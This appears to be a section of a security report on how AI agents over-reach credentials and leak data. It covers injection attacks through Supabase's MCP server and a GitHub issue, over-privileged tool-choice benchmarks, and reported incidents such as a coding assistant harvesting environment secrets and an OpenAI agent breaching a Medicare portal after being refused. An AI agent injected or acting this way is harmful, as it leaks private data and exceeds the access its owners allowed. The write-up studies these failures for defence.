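| Approval of each call | Gives a person the chance to stop a suspicious query | People get used to approving, and part of a query may be off the screen |
| Warning around results | Discourages the model from following instructions in the data | The model may follow them anyway |

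Read-only mode would have stopped the attack at step 5. If the agent had also had an email tool, it could still have sent the credentials to the customer, so read-only mode is most useful when the database server is the agent's only connection.

Developers can also lose these restrictions by accident. According to the server's installation guide, Supabase recommends read-only mode and project scoping by default, and its dashboard fills them in. But both are options at the end of the server's web address, and the address in the guide's general example omits them. A developer who copies that example gives the agent write access to every project in the organisation. Developers who set up OAuth access by hand must still grant all available scopes, including write access, so the token doesn't supply the missing limits, and agents with equivalent tokens can have very different access depending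 on the address used.

The advice to avoid production data is sound but hard to follow for the people who most need it. Supabase admitted that its first reaction was to dispute how General Analysis had set up the server. It then realised that many vibe coders have no test database and build directly on the live one. A small business could make a development copy with invented customers, though Supabase's feature for making such copies requires a paid plan.

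Supabase publishes another MCP server that connects to an app through the ordinary API, so the app's row-level policies still apply. If the agent uses a customer's own sign-in, a successful injection can leak only what that customer could already read. Supabase warns developers not to give customers the main server because it works with the developer's permissions, so this one is better suited to a customer-facing assistant.

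### One GitHub token for public and private code

A similar attack works on GitHub, a website where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated it in May 2025 with GitHub's official MCP server. The server works through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes, so one connection gave access to both public and private repositories.

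The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. Anyone can report a problem in a public repository by opening an issue, and the researchers opened one containing instructions for an agent. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop app, to look at the public repository's issues. The agent read the instructions, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that anyone could read. The information included the account owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

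The attack used only operations that the account's owner could legitimately perform, not a bug in GitHub's server, so GitHub could not fix the problem by correcting the server's code alone. Invariant Labs proposed a rule that blocks any call to a second repository in the same session. The rule would have stopped this leak even if the malicious text went undetected, but it would also stop a programmer from asking an agent to compare two of her own projects. A token limited to the public repository would have had a similar effect, provided the programmer knew in advance which repositories the task required.

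Invariant Labs says that the problem affects any agent using the server, whatever the model. Any such agent does have the same access, but a different model might have ignored the instructions in the issue. Invariant Labs sells tools to block such attacks, and it published one successful demonstration with no success rate. By default, the app asked for approval before each call, but according to Invariant Labs, many users allow calls permanently and stop checking.

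### Google Maps keys that began to work with Gemini

Moltbook's key had too much access because someone had left out a setting, but Google's customers could follow Google's instructions and still end up with an exposed key. For over a decade, Google told developers that the API keys for services such as Google Maps were not secret. Its Maps documentation tells them to paste the key into a web page, where every visitor can read it. The key identified the project to bill, and a thief could do little with it except use maps at the owner's expense.

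Google later accepted keys of the same format for Gemini, its family of language models. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, a February 2026 article for the security company Truffle Security, explains how an old key could gain access:

1. A developer creates a key for Maps and publishes it on a company's website. Unless she restricts it, the key works with every API that the company's project has enabled.
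2. Years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same project, perhaps to build a prototype.
3. The Maps key now works with Gemini as well. Google sends no warning, and the key on the website looks the same as before.

A stranger can copy the key from the page and use it to request the project's uploaded files and stored context from Gemini's API. If the colleague's prototype was an assistant that answers questions about contracts, those files might include the contracts. The stranger could also use Gemini at the company's expense, which Leon estimates could cost thousands of dollars a day. Or they could exhaust the company's quota so that its own assistant stops working.

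Truffle searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that gave access to Gemini in this way. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. The figure is Truffle's own count and covers only pages in the archive, so the true number was probably higher. It does not show how many projects had private files or were attacked. Leon tested one of Google's keys by asking only for a list of available models. That key had been on a Google product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

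### Whether the developers or Google made the mistake

Truffle reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. Google had some grounds for this position, since developers could restrict any key to particular services, and a developer who had limited her key to Maps would have been safe. Google's console also displayed a warning about unauthorised use when developers created an unrestricted key.

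Leon replied that this was more than a customer's misconfiguration, because the developer had published a harmless key, as Google advised, and someone else's later action made it sensitive. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, also blamed Google for changing the rules without telling anyone. Leon and PPC Land have the stronger argument, especially since Google can't expect customers to avoid a mistake that its own engineers made when they followed the same instructions and left such keys on public pages.

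After Truffle sent those examples, Google reclassified the report from a customer issue to a bug on 2 December and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December it had begun to block exposed keys from using Gemini, and in January it classified the flaw as a privilege escalation. On 2 February it was still working on the underlying cause, and Leon had seen no finished fix when he published.

Google published plans to block leaked keys from using Gemini, notify their owners, and limit new keys from AI Studio, its website for Gemini developers, to Gemini alone. The limit on new keys prevents a stolen Gemini key from working with other services, but it doesn't stop an unrestricted Maps key that someone created in Google Cloud and published years ago from working with Gemini. Customers with those older keys depend on Google to find the leak or have to check for themselves. Leon recommends checking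 the oldest keys first in any project that has Gemini enabled, because developers are most likely to have published those under the old advice.

BodySnatcher had a similar origin, since ServiceNow had put its agents behind an older chatbot API.

### Where the limit was

None of the four credentials revealed how much it could do. The limit was in another part of the system, often under someone else's control:

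| Credential | What determined its reach | Who could have narrowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook's publishable key | Row-level security on each table | Moltbook's developer |
| The role used by Supabase's MCP server | Its exemption from row-level security | The developer who connected the agent |
| The GitHub user's token | The repositories her account could open | The user |
| A Google Maps key | The APIs enabled in the project | The project's administrators, or Google by changing the default |

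A person who knew where to look could have checked each of these limits. The developer using Cursor could have learned that `service_role` ignores policies, and a Google customer could have listed the enabled APIs in the console. A language model has less to go on, because its only sign that a table or repository is off limits is a failed call, and an over-powerful key lets the call succeed. Here, strangers' instructions led the agents to use that extra access, though agents sometimes choose broader tools than they need without such instructions.

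A list of an organisation's keys is therefore of limited use without a record of what each key can currently access, and that record can go out of date when a colleague enables an API or adds a table. Wiz and Truffle both confirmed the exposure by sending a simple request with a key taken from a public page. The owners could have sent the same request after every such change.

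## Tools that return more than the task needs: the AgentRaft study

An agent can disclose private data even when its credentials are properly scoped and nobody is attacking it. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to find the date and amount of her latest payment and email them to an auditor. The agent read the payment file and sent the email, but included her credit card number and security code. She was entitled to read the file and to email the auditor, so neither operation broke an access rule.

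The researchers blame data leaks on tools that return too much data and language models that are poor at selecting which parts of it belong in a particular message. To measure how often this happens, they built AgentRaft, a program that tests an agent's tools in combination.

### What counts as over-exposure

Lin and colleagues define over-exposed data, D_OE, with a formula:

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

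- D_total is all the data that the source returned.
- D_trans is all the data that the agent passed to the sink.
- D_int is the data that the user asked to share.
- D_nec is the data that the sink needs to carry out the request, even if the user didn't mention it.

The symbol ∪ combines two sets, \ removes the members of one set from another, and ∩ keeps only the members that two sets share.

Suppose the payment record has six fields, and the agent emails four of them to the auditor with a greeting:

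| Item | In the record (D_total) | Sent (D_trans) | Requested (D_int) or needed (D_nec) | Over-exposed (D_OE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment date | Yes | Yes | Requested | No |
| Amount | Yes | Yes | Requested | No |
| Card number | Yes | Yes | Neither | Yes |
| Security code | Yes | Yes | Neither | Yes |
| Cardholder's name | Yes | No | Neither | No |
| Billing address | Yes | No | Neither | No |
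| Auditor's email address | No | Yes | Needed | No |
| Greeting | No | Yes | Neither | No |

D_trans has six members. Removing the date, the amount and the auditor's address leaves the card number, the security code and the greeting. The greeting didn't come from the record, so the intersection with D_total removes it. D_OE is therefore the card number and the security code.

The formula counts only the data an agent passes on, so it leaves out the cardholder's name and billing address, which the agent never sent to the auditor. Both still entered the model's context and so reached the company that hosts the model. The formula also gives every field equal weight, so an unnecessary reference number counts as much as a card number.

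### How AgentRaft looks for leaks

AgentRaft starts by building a tool call graph. Each node is a function that a tool offers, and an arrow connects two functions if the output of one can serve as the input of the other. The program first compares data types, so a function that returns text can connect to one that accepts text or a list of texts. This allows too many pairs, since an email's body and a file's location are both text but can't be used interchangeably. A language model therefore reads the functions' descriptions and removes the pairs that make no sense. When the researchers checked the graphs, they found 301 correct arrows, 11 wrong ones and 20 missing.

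The researchers labelled the sources and sinks by hand. AgentRaft then lists every chain of functions that leads from a source to a sink without repeating a function. A short chain might read an email and send another, while a longer one might search for a spreadsheet, read it and email the result.

Next, AgentRaft writes prompts that should make the agent follow each chain. It joins stock instructions, one for each arrow in the chain, and a language model fills in the names of actual files, contacts and fields. Each prompt specifies which fields to share, so any other field that reaches the sink is a possible leak. The agents followed the intended chain for 2,845 of the 3,035 prompts.

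The last step uses taint tracking, which labels data where it enters a program and traces where it goes. AgentRaft labels every field outside the user's request, follows it through later calls, and records what reaches the sink. Three models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) then judge whether the task required each extra field, and the majority decides. Their instructions draw on privacy laws from the European Union, California and China. The instructions include an example of over-exposure in which a user asks an agent to email the total cost of an order and the agent attaches the full invoice.

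The graph made the search much faster. In the office agent, one of four agents in the study, AgentRaft found 93 of 94 leaking chains with 150 prompts. Prompts that a model wrote without the graph exposed only about a fifth of them after 300 attempts. However, 94 is also the number of leaking chains that AgentRaft found in its full test of that agent, so we can learn little from the comparison about leaks that AgentRaft can't detect.

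### Three percentages with different denominators

| What leaked | Result | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | 347 of 608 (57.07%) | All the chains from a source to a sink in the four agents' graphs |
| Prompts | 1,158 of 3,035 (38.15%) | All the prompts that AgentRaft generated, about five per chain |
| Fields | 1,803 of 2,756 (65.42%) | Only the fields that agents sent in response to the 1,158 prompts that leaked |

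The percentage is higher for chains than for prompts because each chain had about five prompts, any of which could leak. The chains that leaked did so on an average of 3.3 prompts, so the leaks were not isolated accidents. Still, a developer who tried only one prompt could easily have seen a clean message and concluded that the chain was safe.

When an agent leaked, roughly two-thirds of the fields it sent were unnecessary. Lin and colleagues describe this percentage in their introduction as a share of all transmitted fields, but a note to their results limits it to the prompts that leaked. The other 1,877 prompts presumably led agents to send many appropriate fields. If each had produced just one, the over-exposed share of all fields would fall to about 39%.

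The office, software development and social media agents each leaked on 61% to 63% of their chains. The data analysis agent leaked on 39%.

### A constructed test with 107 functions

The researchers collected 6,675 tools from MCP.so, an online directory, but did not test them all. They used the collection to identify common types of work, then built four agents in AgentDojo, an open-source environment for testing agents. The agents' toolsets list 121 functions, of which 107 appear in the evaluated graphs. One language model helped choose the tools, and another generated the files and messages, which included sensitive details by design. All four agents ran on GPT-5.1, so the results cover only one model.

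A chosen set of tools may differ from published tools as a whole. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 48.8% of 400 randomly selected MCP servers completed the opening exchange with a client, compared with 66.7% of a hand-picked group. The paper doesn't compare how much data the servers returned, so it doesn't show whether AgentRaft's selection raised or lowered the leak rate.

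Some of the leaks were also less serious than the definition of a sink implies. A sink is defined as a function that sends data to a third party, but the researchers' list includes functions that write a file, update a note or add a browser bookmark. Judging by their names, none of the data analysis agent's seven sinks necessarily sends anything to another person. Copying a card number into one's own file is careless, but less serious than emailing it to an auditor. Excluding that agent, which leaked least, would raise the share of leaking chains to 62%, but the office and software agents have similar sinks.

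AgentRaft's stock instructions may also have encouraged over-sharing. To connect reading an email to sending one, AgentRaft tells the agent to send an email based on the content it has just read. An agent could take this as permission to include more than the fields named elsewhere in the prompt. The researchers didn't report how often the same tasks leaked data when people described them in their own words.

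The percentages also don't predict how often an ordinary user's request will leak data, because AgentRaft gives a chain that people use daily the same weight as one they may never use. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark for agents that operate computers, warns against treating leakage rates from a stress test as estimates of harm to real users.

The evidence from commercial products consists of a few examples. In Shortwave, an email app, a user asked an agent to send a collaborator a workspace ID, and it also sent access tokens. An assistant called Pokee was supposed to send a Zoom account ID from a spreadsheet, but it also sent the user's phone number and email address. The paper attributes the payment example to Pokee in one place and Shortwave in another. These cases suggest that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but the researchers couldn't measure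 how often it occurs there because they had no access to the products' internal records.

### Who decides what was necessary

Most people would agree that an auditor doesn't need a card's security code. It is less clear whether she needs the last four digits of the card number, which she might use to match the payment to a bank statement. AgentRaft uses its three models to make such decisions.

To check the models' verdicts, the researchers examined 100 leaking prompts for each agent by hand. They agreed that 97.48% of the fields the models had flagged were unnecessary, and found that the models had caught 98.25% of all the unnecessary fields in those prompts. But AgentRaft had already flagged all 400 prompts as leaks, so the check doesn't measure how many leaks the models missed in the prompts it hadn't flagged.

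The figures for the vote are also hard to reconcile. In the office agent's sample, the three models judging alone wrongly flagged 32, 38 and 42 of 94 necessary fields, a total of 112 errors. The vote reportedly wrongly flagged only four. A majority vote fails on a field when at least two of the three models are wrong. If that happened on only four fields, the models could have made at most three errors on each of those and one on each of the other 90:

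3 × 4 + 1 × 90 = 102

The vote must have failed on at least nine fields for the total to reach 112 errors. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have failed on about 33 fields, and about one in six flagged fields would have been a false alarm. The models may have judged the fields again for the vote and given different answers, but the paper doesn't report this. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the reported accuracy is less reliable than its precision implies.

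### What later studies found

Three later studies measured related failures, though none repeated AgentRaft's test. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) decided what data each of 1,182 invented tasks required before they tested any agent, rather than leaving that judgment to a model. In one task, a user asks for a patient's glucose level and one other blood-sugar measurement. The agent can request just those two fields or the whole record, which includes the patient's home address and national identity number. The researchers confirmed in advance that the narrow request was enough.

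GPT-5.1, the model in AgentRaft's agents, took in data outside the task's limits in 20.56% of cases. Rates for the ten models ranged from 6.77% to 51.95%, and models that completed more tasks tended to do so more often. A small Llama model had the lowest rate, but it completed only 54% of its tasks, so its rate may be low partly because it was less capable.

The 20.56% doesn't contradict AgentRaft's 38.15%, because Zhang and colleagues measured what agents collected, whereas AgentRaft measured what agents sent on. GPT-5.1 repeated the extra information in its final answer in only about 4% of cases. When it had collected too much but left the extra information out of that answer, a follow-up question in the same conversation got it to reveal the information about three-quarters of the time.

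A joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes used tasks closer to ordinary office work. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave three unnamed models 12 harmless tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and writing help pages. The tools returned unfiltered responses through MCP. People wrote specific yes-or-no criteria for each task, and a model applied them.

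The agents met about 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, depending on the model and the set of tasks. But a single lapse makes a run unsafe, and the share of runs that met every criterion ranged from 36.5% to 100%. The agents usually recognised passwords and API keys as sensitive. They did worse when the context determined what they could share, such as when they turned customers' support tickets into a public help page. One agent revealed a customer's internal risk flags to the customer after noting in its reasoning that it must not do so.

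These results support AgentRaft's finding that harmless requests often lead to leaks, but they also show large differences between models. The rates are not directly comparable with AgentRaft's because the criteria cover wrong recipients and broken company policies as well as unnecessary data. The two institutes also built their test systems separately, and when they ran the same model on the same tasks, their shares of fully safe runs differed by up to 7.5 percentage points. Another team could therefore repeat AgentRaft's test faithfully and get a noticeably different percentage.

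*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) reports higher rates for three older models. Under ordinary instructions, 81% to 88% of tool calls contained unnecessary sensitive data. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced this to between 36% and 76%. The study used only 20 tasks, all containing personal information. The sensitive data came from the user's request rather than a tool's response, so tools that returned less data would not have prevented these leaks. For example, a user might ask about the weather near her oncologist at a named cancer hospital. The agent then sends the weather service the hospital's name and full address, although the city would be enough.

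### Whether wrapping a secure API adds risk

Wrapping a well-secured API for agents adds little access-control risk, provided the wrapper uses the user's own permissions and not a more powerful identity such as Supabase's `service_role`. The wrapper only forwards the agent's requests, and the service checks them just as it would check an app's.

The leaks in the AgentRaft study didn't depend on anyone reading a forbidden record, so stricter checks on who may open a record would not have prevented them. The results are therefore not evidence against the access checks.

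The evidence on the quantity of data goes against the assumption. In the payment example, one service can check that the user may read the record, and another can check that she may send email. Neither check covers which fields she wanted the auditor to have. In a conventional program, a developer chooses the fields once by writing code that copies the date and amount into the message, and a tester can confirm that it copies nothing else. With an agent, the model selects the fields again for every request. Both APIs can therefore pass their security tests while the agent that connects them leaks data. Fuzzing, in which testers send an API many generated requests, can reveal an excessive response but not whether an agent will forward it.

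Developers may not know how much a tool returns until they call it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that only 234 of 1,856 sampled MCP tools declared the structure of their output. Very large responses tend to attract attention because they cause faults. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists seven reports of oversized or poorly divided responses, which can exceed a model's context limit or stall the program. A card number and security code add fewer than 25 characters, too few to cause these faults.

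In defense of the assumption, people over-share too. A clerk might have forwarded the whole payment file, and her email program would not have stopped her. AgentRaft didn't compare agents with clerks or conventional programs, so its percentages don't show how much risk the wrapper added. A better test would give the same model the same prompts twice, once with tools that return full records and once with tools that return only the necessary fields.

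Returning less data would partly solve the problem, because D_OE can contain only members of D_total. If the payment tool returned just the date and amount, the agent could not send the card number unless it obtained it elsewhere. Filtering the response before the model reads it would have the same effect, and wouldn't depend on the model's judgement. Lin and colleagues recommend dividing broad tools into narrower ones, but this sacrifices some flexibility. For example, an agent couldn't use a tool that returns only dates and amounts to tell the user which card she paid with.

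## Agents that choose broader access than they need: the ToolPrivBench study

Dividing a broad tool into narrower ones, as Lin and colleagues recommend, limits an agent only if the agent uses the narrow ones. The developer may have to keep the broad tool for tasks that need it, and the model then chooses between them on every request. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures how often models pick a tool with more access than a task requires. The eleven models tested did this in 3% to 65% of tasks, often after a temporary error.

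### Six tools for each task

ToolPrivBench has 544 tasks. Each consists of a user's request and six tools, three narrow and three broad, and any of the six can complete the request alone. In one task, the user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course and mentions that she has met the prerequisites. The narrow tools enrol her through an adviser, the registrar or the course website. The broad ones force the entry as an administrator, write directly to the database or edit files on the server.

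The researchers had a language model write the tasks and told it to describe the tools neutrally, without words such as "safe" or "dangerous", so the agent has to judge how much access a tool gives from its name and function. A name like `admin_force_entry_tool` is still a strong hint. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, checked that each tool could do the job, and human reviewers discarded doubtful cases. The results depend on these checks, because an agent that picks a broad tool when the narrow ones can't finish the job hasn't made a mistake.

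The tools are simulations that return prewritten text. The first call to any narrow tool returns a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. A second call to the same tool succeeds, and the broad tools work the first time. The agent has at most five turns, in which it can retry, switch to another tool or stop. Its instructions cover retrying and switching but not access.

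### Scoring a calendar task

Yang and colleagues call the choice of a broad tool, t_h, over-privileged if there is another tool, t_ℓ, such that

t_ℓ ∈ U and p(t_ℓ) < p(t_h)

Here p is a tool's level of privilege, and U is the set of tools that can do the job and that the agent has not ruled out. A narrow tool stays in U until the agent tries it. The over-privileged tool use rate is the share of tasks in which the agent makes such a choice within five turns. A second measure, the pre-escalation exploration depth, counts the different narrow tools the agent tries before its first broad one.

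Suppose the office worker asks her assistant when her next meeting is. Its narrow tools are `next_event`, `list_my_events` and `search_my_events`. One of its broad tools is `search_workspace`, which also reads her email and files. Four possible runs would score as follows:

| Run | Calls | Narrow tools tried before a broad one | Over-privileged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `search_workspace` succeeds | 0 | Yes |
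| B | `next_event` fails, then succeeds | No broad tool used | No |
| C | `next_event` and `list_my_events` fail, then `search_workspace` succeeds | 2 | Yes |
| D | All three narrow tools fail once, then `search_workspace` succeeds | 3 | No |

Two of the four runs are over-privileged, so the rate is 50%. The assistant gives the right time in all four, so checking only its answers would not reveal the difference. Run D doesn't count as over-privileged because the assistant had already tried every narrow tool, although a second call to any of them would have worked. The measure therefore doesn't penalise an agent that tries each narrow tool once and never retries.

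### How the models differed

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, followed by LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Four other models exceeded 30%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%, and Claude's rate works out to 2.6%, or 14 tasks. Size alone doesn't explain the spread, since Qwen3.5-397B has about fifty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B and still had a rate of about 33%.

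GPT-5.2 may have had a small advantage, because the benchmark kept only tasks that GPT-5.2 had judged solvable with the narrow tools. Claude and GLM-5 played no part in that selection and scored slightly better, so the advantage can't explain low rates in general.

The percentages don't show how often agents choose broader access than they need in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues left out fields such as music and sport, where few tools give sensitive access, and every task offers three broad tools that the task doesn't require.

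They also sorted the tasks by the kind of excess access the broad tools gave:

| Risk type | What the broad tool does | Average of eleven models | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority escalation | Uses administrator rights where a user's would do | 38% | 83.5% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Safety bypass | Skips a validation or approval step | 34% | 87.1% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
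| Temporal persistence | Makes a lasting change where a temporary one would do | 29% | 49.5% | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Data over-exposure | Retrieves or reveals more data than the task needs | 27% | 54.5% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| Scope expansion | Affects more users or systems than the request concerns | 16% | 37.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that models favour actions that remove a restriction, such as an administrator's override, because these actions make the task easier to complete. That explanation fits Qwen3-8B, which skipped a safety step in most of the tasks that offered the chance. It fits the more careful models, GPT-5.2 and Claude, less well, because they rarely skipped such steps and were most likely to go wrong by making a lasting change. A company that uses one of these models might therefore look first for permanent settings and standing permissions that its agent left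 behind.

### What a failed call changes

GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool in 53 tasks, a rate of 9.7%. It did so immediately in only five of them. In 13 it did so after one narrow tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

GPT-5.2's tendency to choose a broad tool grows faster with each failure than the raw counts indicate. The model chose one on its first turn in 0.9% of the 544 tasks, and after the first failure in 2.4% of the remaining 539. After the second failure, the share was at least 6.7%, and probably well above that, because any run in which the model had successfully retried its first tool had already ended.

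Yang and colleagues found similar patterns in several other models and propose that repeated failures make a model doubt the narrow tools, but the counts don't establish that this is the reason. A model that has seen two services fail might also infer a wider outage and pick the tool most likely to avoid it, which would be sensible if access didn't matter. The benchmark also has no version in which the narrow tools work the first time, so the evidence about the effect of failure comes from comparing earlier and later turns.

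These errors may not occur when developers test an agent. If every service had been working, GPT-5.2 would have finished most tasks with its first narrow call, and a tester would have seen five bad choices instead of 53.

Agents can also respond to an error by skipping a safeguard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks that each required a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it or checking access rights before querying a database. When the researchers made the protective service fail, the agents went on without protection in 41 of 249 runs. With random faults, they did so in 9 of 247 runs, partly because fewer of those faults hit the protective service. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so the user would have received the expected result.

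The agents also omitted protection in 84 of 251 runs in which nothing had failed. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after an error, because in most of its runs it hadn't applied one.

In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues varied how many times the service could fail. DeepSeek V4 Pro abandoned protection more often as failures accumulated, as Yang and colleagues had seen with GPT-5.2. It did so in 7 of 36 runs with up to one failure, 16 with up to two and 20 with up to three. Qwen Plus showed no such rise, with 13, 10 and 11.

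Clearer error messages made little difference. Agents dropped the safeguard in 43 of 143 runs when the message stated that the step had failed, and in 48 of 142 when it listed the step's status as unknown. In 68 runs, the agent still planned to go ahead after receiving a valid report that the safeguard was not in place.

An attacker could exploit this without writing a prompt injection. Ma and colleagues describe a company whose applications share one request allowance for a document-scanning API. An attacker who controls another application can use up the allowance, so the scanner rejects the agent's requests while the upload service still works. The attacker then only has to wait for the agent to upload a document without scanning it.

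### Safety training, instructions and practice

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably teach it to use narrow tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, a training method of that kind:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Over-privileged tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0% before, 79.5% after | 68.8% before, 62.5% after |
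| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.6% before, 85.8% after | 50.4% before, 60.7% after |

Enrolling a student is a harmless request, so training a model to refuse harmful requests gives it no reason to refuse this one.

Another remedy is to state the least-privilege rule in the system message. The researchers told the agent to prefer tools with minimal permissions and, after a failure, to retry or try others at the same level before using a broader one. This takes a few lines of text and works with any hosted model. It reduced over-privileged choices in the three Qwen3 models they tested, but had less effect once narrow tools had begun to fail, which is disappointing because the instruction about failures almost describes the solution to the test.

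The most effective remedy was further training, in two stages. The model first studied 1,994 worked examples in which an agent compared the tools' permissions and kept to the narrow ones. It then practised on 1,199 new tasks and received a score for each attempt. Finishing with narrow tools earned 1 point, trying all three narrow tools before a broad one earned 0.3, and using a broad tool any earlier lost 1 point. When the researchers had one model practise without first studying the examples, its scores fell to nearly zero and stayed there.

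Training reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7%, and a version that reasons before acting ended at 18.9%. In one test, a user asked Qwen3-4B to correct an article's publication time, but the website's editing API returned an error because it was down for maintenance. Before training, the model used an administrator's override that skipped the editorial checks. After training, it submitted a correction through the normal editorial process and tried again when that timed out.

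The training reduced the models' general ability only slightly. Qwen3-4B lost about three points on a test of tool selection and two on a mathematics test, while Qwen3-8B lost one point at most. The second stage ran on a single machine with eight graphics processors, which many companies can afford. However, a company can't apply the method to a closed model unless the provider allows that kind of training.

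The improvement may also be less general than it seems. The practice tasks didn't overlap with the test tasks, but they shared a pattern of errors, in which a narrow tool fails once and then works. A model could lower its over-reach rate a good deal by learning to repeat a failed call, without learning anything about access. Testing the trained models on longer outages would help settle this. Even after training, Qwen3-8B over-reached nearly three times as often as GPT-5.2 did without it.

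### Two incidents that NordLayer reported

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* recounts two incidents at unnamed businesses that the security company NordLayer described in November 2026. As a vendor, NordLayer has an interest in the problem, and TechRadar cites no independent confirmation.

In the first incident, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes. The project's instructions pointed it to a configuration file containing an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service. The file also held production passwords and credentials for the company's human resources and business intelligence systems. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. Later, while working on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, stored values that included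 more passwords. It then pointed out that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

The second step resembles the escalation in ToolPrivBench because the assistant responded to an obstacle by collecting far more than it needed. But the obstacle was a missing file, not a temporary error, so retrying wouldn't have helped. The assistant could have avoided the broader access by stopping and asking the engineer for the token.

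The other incident is weaker evidence about models because the assistant helped an employee get around a restriction in a way the employee had suggested. The employee wanted pages from Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the approved MCP connection appeared to block access to them. The employee asked whether an API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it would.

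### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicine opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model at the time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

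*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) quotes the best evidence of how the agent got in, an email that OpenAI sent in September to Services Australia, which runs Medicare. According to the email, the agent discovered that anyone could run commands on the server through the portal's public interface without logging in. It used this to read parts of the program's files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or credentials. Services Australia later confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

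In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the agent found a way around "blocks", and his deputy, Richard Marles, says it acted after the portal refused it certain information. None of these accounts identifies the type of flaw or explains what the refusals looked like. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated", which could describe many kinds of flaw.

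The incident fits the general pattern of agents using broader access when they meet an obstacle, but it differs from ToolPrivBench in two ways. Agents in the benchmark had permission to use every tool, whereas nobody had given this agent access to the portal's internal files. The benchmark also always provides a narrow tool that is sufficient for the task, while the public statistics may not have contained the answer this agent was looking for. The benchmark's percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often agents break into websites.

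### Removing the broad tools

Deployers who are worried about broad tools can remove them. In ToolPrivBench, this would reduce every model's rate of choosing them to zero and leave every task possible. An assistant that only answers questions about a calendar has no use for a tool that searches email, so its developer should leave that tool out. After BodySnatcher, ServiceNow similarly removed the preinstalled agent that could create records in any table.

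The objection is weaker for an assistant with many jobs. On Monday the office worker may ask when a meeting is, and on Tuesday she may ask for the contract it concerns, which may require the tool that searches her files. Her employer could use controls outside the model to offer the agent different tools for each request, but someone has to decide in advance which tool each request needs. If the agent is given broader access than a request needs, the model's preference determines whether it uses that access.

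Some tools are too general to remove. A coding agent usually works through a command line, which can do almost anything the programmer can. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes Glow Labs' research on agents whose users wanted proof that a change to a screen worked. GitHub accepts images for a code review only through the browser, so the agents couldn't attach their screenshots from the command line, and some put them in public repositories instead. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted pictures of a utility company's billing records.

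Glow Labs found such images from more than 300 organisations. At about a third of them, developers were running gitshot, a tool made for publishing screenshots. A security team could have banned gitshot, but that would not have stopped the agent at the manufacturer, which needed only the ordinary ability to create a repository. It also would not have stopped the agent in Glow Labs' own test, which did the same thing while running on Claude Opus 5. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same company, had the lowest rate in ToolPrivBench, so a good score on a list of ready-made tools may not predict what an agent will do with a command line. In the Medicare case, the broad access came from a flaw in someone else's server, so the deployer could not have prevented it by removing tools from the agent's list.

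Blocking a way to do a task can also leave the task unfinished. Ma and colleagues tested a control that blocked any operation without its safeguard, and no agent lost protection in the runs that used it. But when the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks. It completed 21 of 33 when the control also gave the agent instructions for proceeding safely with the tools it already had. The employee who couldn't open the Confluence pages had no such instructions and looked for an API token.

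## Finding and testing the API surface of an agent system

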